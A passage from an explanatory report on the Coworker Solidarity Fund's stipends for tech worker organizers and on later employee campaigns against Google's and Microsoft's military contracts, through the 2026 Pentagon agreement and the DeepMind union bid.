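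She offered to match the first $100,000, and colleagues pledged that much within about three hours. Pledges soon reached $115,000 from 21 current and former employees, an average of about $5,500 each, according to *Google employees raise more than $200,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018). By early December the fund stood at about $250,000 (*Meet the Google engineer getting its workers ready to strike* (2018)), evidently including her match. The strike never happened, and it is unclear how much of the pledged money her colleagues paid.

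Fong-Jones did pay, using her severance from Google for the first donation to the new fund. When she gave notice in early 2019, Google pressed her to leave a month sooner and agreed to speed up her stock grants as severance. The Los Angeles Times put the donation at $90,000, while *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* (Vanian, 2022) put it at $100,000.

She turned to Coworker.org because she did not want to manage a large pool of money alone. Its staff had been researching ways to finance worker organizing since 2018. They helped incorporate the Coworker Solidarity Fund in 2020, and it took its first applications that December.

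The new fund is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, while Coworker.org is a 501(c)(3) charity. The Coworker Solidarity Fund says only that this structure is the most effective way to give groups of workers a home for their own mutual aid funds. The likely reason is that a charity must serve charitable purposes and may do only limited lobbying. Giving cash to a well-paid engineer because she organized a protest is hard to justify as charity. A 501(c)(4) has more freedom to make such payments and to lobby, but donations to it are generally not tax-deductible.

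The two organizations have separate boards and finances but share staff, according to Shareable's *The Solidarity Fund is helping labor organizers take on Big Tech*. Antonio Aguilera, the fund's executive director, is also a senior director at Coworker.org.

### How a worker gets a stipend

The Tech Workers Fund, the organization's oldest fund, is open to people who work or have worked for a technology company in any job, directly or through a contractor. Applicants must be organizing with coworkers or pressing people in power at a technology company for better working conditions. They must also be at least 18, have a US bank account and a Social Security or taxpayer number, and not have received a stipend before.

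The application takes 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants answer four questions in up to 50 words each, including what they want to change and what they have done about it. They can attach evidence, such as screenshots. Staff check eligibility and tell applicants within two weeks whether they have reached the next stage, a phone call of 15 to 30 minutes. Staff and a committee of current and former tech workers then assess the application, and applicants get an answer within two weeks of the call. Successful applicants receive the money in a single payment.

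The money is taxable, but the fund attaches no conditions to it. The fund suggests spending it on legal fees, travel, or a phone that the employer does not own, and advises against using work email for organizing. Recipients may answer an optional survey two or three months later.

The fund can help people whom labor law does not protect, such as independent contractors. Erica Mighetto, a Lyft driver, received a stipend in the first round and called it "a saving grace". The fund's stated purpose also includes helping workers address their company's impact on the world, so it can pay workers who protest one of their company's contracts and may have no legal protection for doing so.

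The committee has considerable discretion. It considers whether an applicant's actions fit the fund's values, which include "collective liberation from white supremacy, patriarchy, and other systems of oppression", so someone who organized in defense of Damore would presumably be turned down. It may also use what its members already know about an applicant. Berland is its co-chair and several other members have worked at Google, according to the Coworker Solidarity Fund. They should be good at recognizing real organizing there, but they will know some of the applicants.

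### Where the money came from and how far it goes

By January 2022, Vanian reported, the fund had raised about $550,000 and paid $140,000 to 56 people, an average of $2,500 each. Fong-Jones had contributed $100,000, and the Omidyar Network had given $350,000 to help with start-up costs. Vanian wrote that much of the money came from tech workers, in amounts from $2 to $10,000. If the $550,000 includes both large gifts, all other donors gave about $100,000 in total.

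The $550,000 probably includes the two gifts. The tax figures below imply that the fund held roughly $325,000 at the start of 2022. If the gifts were separate, the fund would have taken in about $1 million, and its stipends would explain little of the difference between that and $325,000.

Other figures are also slightly off. The fund says its first 50 stipends cost $130,000, but 50 payments of $2,500 come to $125,000. It now reports paying more than $900,000 to more than 300 recipients, or about $3,000 each. The average may exceed $2,500 partly because of larger stipends from an emergency fund for Apple and Netflix workers, which had paid $45,000 to nine people by January 2022. *Invest in infrastructure for worker power*, an appeal by the Coworker Solidarity Fund, attributes the same totals to two worker funds. The website now lists six, so the totals are probably out of date.

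Grantable's *Coworker Solidarity Fund*, a summary of the organization's tax filings, gives these figures:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,407,695 | $580,887 | $1,150,921 |
| 2023 | $248,133 | $1,072,072 | $295,451 |
| 2024 | $315,977 | $217,384 | $293,386 |

In 2023 the fund spent more than four times what it took in, and in 2024 it cut its spending by 80 percent. Its entire 2024 budget would have covered stipends for only 86 people. Grantable labels the filings as a form meant for private foundations, but the fund is not one. Assets also fell slightly in 2024 although revenue was higher than expenses, perhaps because the fund paid off debts. Neither problem can explain such a large overall decline.

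The $2,500 stipend replaces more working time for low-paid workers than for Google employees. Median pay at Google was almost $200,000 a year in 2019, so the stipend replaced a little over three days' pay. It would cover a consultation with a lawyer, but nobody could live on it through a case that lasted more than two years. For a warehouse worker on $20 an hour, it equals about three weeks' full-time wages. Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker on disability leave, told Vanian that the stipend let him keep going to rallies.

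The organization has since opened funds for workers at Starbucks (in 2022) and Amazon, nurses in Asheville, North Carolina, and workers hit by Hurricane Helene. In 2024 it added the *Googlers Emergency Fund*, part of the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which gives priority to people Google fired after the protests over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. The fund offers them up to $3,000 each for rent, health insurance, legal fees and organizing costs, and the committee may give any remaining money to other workers.

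All six funds are currently closed to applications. The Coworker Solidarity Fund says the one for Google workers will reopen when donations reach $10,000, which is enough for three full stipends.

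## Later campaigns against military contracts, from Project Nimbus to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

### Project Nimbus and the sit-ins of April 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of employees and outside activists, wanted the companies to drop the contract. The group said it had not heard from a single executive in three years of protests (Berger, 2024, *‘These mass, illegal firings will not stop us’*).

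Google said the contract was not aimed at sensitive or classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The protesters cited a Time report, published days before the sit-ins, that Google provided cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Both statements could be true, since a defense ministry can also use cloud services for routine work such as payroll and email, but employees had no way to check how the ministry used the service.

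On April 16, 2024, employees sat in for nearly ten hours at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and streamed the protests online. Police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google put the protesters on leave and fired 28 employees the next evening, as Alba and Love (2024) reported in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*. About a week later it fired around 20 more, bringing the total to about 50 by the campaign's count.

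Google cited only conduct as its grounds, saying that the employees had physically impeded colleagues' work, kept colleagues out of its facilities and refused several requests to leave. One protester told Bloomberg that they had obstructed nobody and had left as soon as they were asked. That is hard to reconcile with the nine arrests, but it may be true of protesters who were not arrested. No Tech for Apartheid said that some of the 28 had not taken part in the sit-ins. Google called such claims "just nonsense" and said that video and complaints from colleagues showed all 28 disrupting work inside its buildings.

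Some of those dismissed filed a charge with the NLRB within weeks, but no ruling on it appears to have been published. John Logan, a professor of labor at San Francisco State University, expected tech workers to argue that a say in how their products are used is itself a working condition. If the NLRB accepted that argument, Section 7 would cover most protests against contracts. It still might not protect the people who sat in, because the Supreme Court has allowed employers since 1939 to fire workers who occupy their property and refuse to leave. The strongest cases therefore belong to any dismissed employees who in fact only stood nearby.

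Google kept the contract. The dismissed employees could apply to the Googlers Emergency Fund.

### Microsoft's partial retreat in 2025

Employees at Microsoft ran a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. Microsoft fired two of them in October 2024 after they organized a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Two more lost their jobs in April 2025 after interrupting the company's 50th-anniversary event. In May, the company said it had reviewed the matter and found no evidence that Israel's military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza.

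In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a second review. During the review, protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, and Microsoft fired at least four more employees. In late September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, and Microsoft's terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military continued.

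Press reporting probably did more here than the protests. More than a year of protest had led to dismissals and one review that changed nothing, but Microsoft ended the services within two months of the Guardian's report. The reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so the most influential employees may have been those who talked to journalists and never protested publicly.

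The Guardian's report also gave Microsoft something specific to act on, because it described a use that broke the company's rules. Time had identified a customer, and Google could answer that the customer's work was harmless. This may be partly why Google did nothing.

### The dropped pledge and the Pentagon agreement

In July 2025, five months after Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

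Google made the larger agreement in late April 2026, letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified military networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. More than 600 employees had urged the company not to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

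It is unclear how much the agreement rules out. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a Chinese summary, cites a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency that the agreement excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the details were not public. Critics quoted by Nolan said that the agreement could allow both, with few enforceable limits. Both accounts could be true if the exclusions are written down but Google cannot enforce them. Google might not even learn of violations on a classified network.

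Employees again had to depend on reporters to learn more. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In September, more than four months after Google signed, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described an "intimate relationship" between the companies and the military.

### Google's defense

When Google dropped the pledge, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, defended the Pentagon agreement in similar terms. According to Alex Turner, a researcher who left the laboratory over the agreement, Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't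 changed" (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

That is hard to accept of the principles' text, which no longer contains the weapons clause. The argument about democracies is better. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not Google's management, so it is not obvious that a company should decide which lawful operations deserve good software. Authoritarian states will also use AI in their armed forces whatever Google does. One company's refusal may also achieve little. The Pentagon continued Project Maven after Google left, and the program has reportedly helped with targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

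Turner replied that Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand President Trump makes. The disagreement is mostly about the words "any lawful purpose", which leave the limits to the law. In secret operations, the government itself usually decides what the law permits. People who trust the courts and Congress to correct the government will find this acceptable, but others will want the limits in the contract, as Anthropic did. The argument for working with democracies supports selling to the Pentagon, but not any particular contract terms.

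A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leadership had repeatedly defended Google's work for Israel by describing the technology's uses as administrative. The employee argued that even administrative help makes a war cheaper and faster to fight.

### The resignations of 2026

Turner had tried to stop the agreement from inside Google. In his own time, he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He made his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but the company then signed the agreement. Turner says nobody evaluated his framework. In his account, published in July 2026, he anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms anyway. That seems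 likely, given what happened to Anthropic.

In June a Google director had also resigned over the contracts, saying that "Google management has lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human".

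In 2018 employees resigned while Google was still deciding whether to renew Project Maven, but these three left after it had signed the Pentagon agreement, too late to affect the decision. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the company, and in response DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff.

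### The union bid at DeepMind

In early May 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's staff in London. The employees behind the bid wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old pledge. They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff across DeepMind considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini.

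The unions announced that 98 percent had voted for recognition in a vote of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind, not of all staff. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not give the number of votes. Unsurprisingly, people who had already joined a union wanted it recognized. Google was right to answer that there had been "no vote to unionize".

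On May 19 Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered to meet them through ACAS, a public mediation service. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that can impose recognition, as Reuters explained in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

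The same unions had already taken a claim covering Google UK to that committee, which published a record of it in November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025). They evidently did not win recognition, since Google said in May that it had no recognized union in the UK. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of 40 percent of all the workers it wanted to represent. Now it needs only a majority of the votes cast, and it no longer has to show in advance that most workers probably support it, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

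As of December 1, 2026, DeepMind's London staff were due to vote soon. If more vote yes than no, the unions will bargain for about 1,200 people. The organizers told Steinhorn they hope more than half will vote. The law does not require that turnout, but it would make the result harder for Google to dismiss.

Winning the vote would not give the unions a say over military contracts. Where the state imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and Google has argued that staff can negotiate about nothing else. Google is right about the statutory minimum, and the unions ask for nothing more in their own appeal to staff, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. Google could agree to discuss ethics as well, but employees would have to persuade or pressure it. The right to refuse projects looks like their most realistic demand,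 because it concerns an employee's own duties and would not require Google to give up a customer.

### Have employees lost their leverage?

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, writers who have organized in the industry, argue that layoffs and AI have reduced tech employees' leverage since 2022. People who fear for their jobs take fewer risks, and a threat to quit is less effective against a company that is trying to shrink. Current and former Google employees gave Nolan much the same explanation.

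The letters at Google fit this argument. Nearly 4,000 employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, and just over 600 signed the one in 2026, when the workforce was about twice as large. But the firings of 2024 may also explain the smaller number, since employees who saw Google fire about 50 people over Project Nimbus might keep quiet even in a strong job market.

DeepMind is the hardest case for Tan and Redwine. Its researchers are scarce and difficult to replace, and the laboratory has not had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. The sources there are union supporters, and the publisher, The Worker Agency, is an advocacy firm for workers, so some optimism is to be expected. Even so, the company moved to rewrite its contracts after one engineer publicly resigned, so it is plainly worried about its researchers. The organizers don't expect the researchers' leverage to last,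 so they want a union now, before managers can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

Yet these employees could not stop the Pentagon agreement. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that leverage had never been very direct, and had always meant making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. By that standard, employees could have kept all their bargaining power since 2018 and still lost. The government did not punish Google for giving up Project Maven, but Anthropic lost the business of the Pentagon and military contractors after its refusal in 2026. Employees may have become weaker, but the penalty for refusing the Pentagon has also grown much larger, which Tan and Redwine's explanation leaves out.

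Employees have organized in larger numbers around their own jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, is open to employees and contractors of Google's parent company but has no general right to bargain for them. Its members rallied for job protections in July 2026. That month, more than 4,500 Google workers demanded safeguards against layoffs, soon after Alphabet reported quarterly revenue of $109.9 billion (TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*). That is about seven times as many as signed the letter against the Pentagon agreement. The demand is safer to make because it concerns working conditions, which Section 7 clearly covers. So layoffs do not silence everyone, though they may change what people are willing to sign. Google does not appear to have granted the protections.

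For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Cella Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 tech worker-organizers in the United States about their motives, methods and difficulties, including engineers, product managers, customer support staff, logistics workers, gig workers and union employees. Many described unstable and fragmented work, which gave them reasons to organize but also made organizing harder. They responded by building communities and helping colleagues see their problems as political. The study cannot show how common these experiences are, because everyone interviewed was already organizing. It is better evidence of the difficulties organizers face than of why most of their colleagues never join.

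Since October 30, 2026, British law has given unions a right to enter workplaces to recruit, so Google employees there did not have to win this access from the company. Employers who keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000. Three days after the right took effect, Google announced that Prospect, a third union, could meet staff in its UK offices, where the company employs more than 7,000 people. Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say in how Google introduces AI, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

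### Coworker.org's part

There is no record of Coworker.org taking part in the 2026 campaigns. The CWU and Unite ran the recognition bid in London, and the Alphabet Workers Union campaigned for job security. Steinhorn credits the Tech Workers Coalition, which launched the 2018 petition on Coworker.org's site, with helping to build interest in unions at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Coworker.org may have advised individual employees privately, as it did in 2017. Its help that year became known only because Fong-Jones and her colleagues talked about it.
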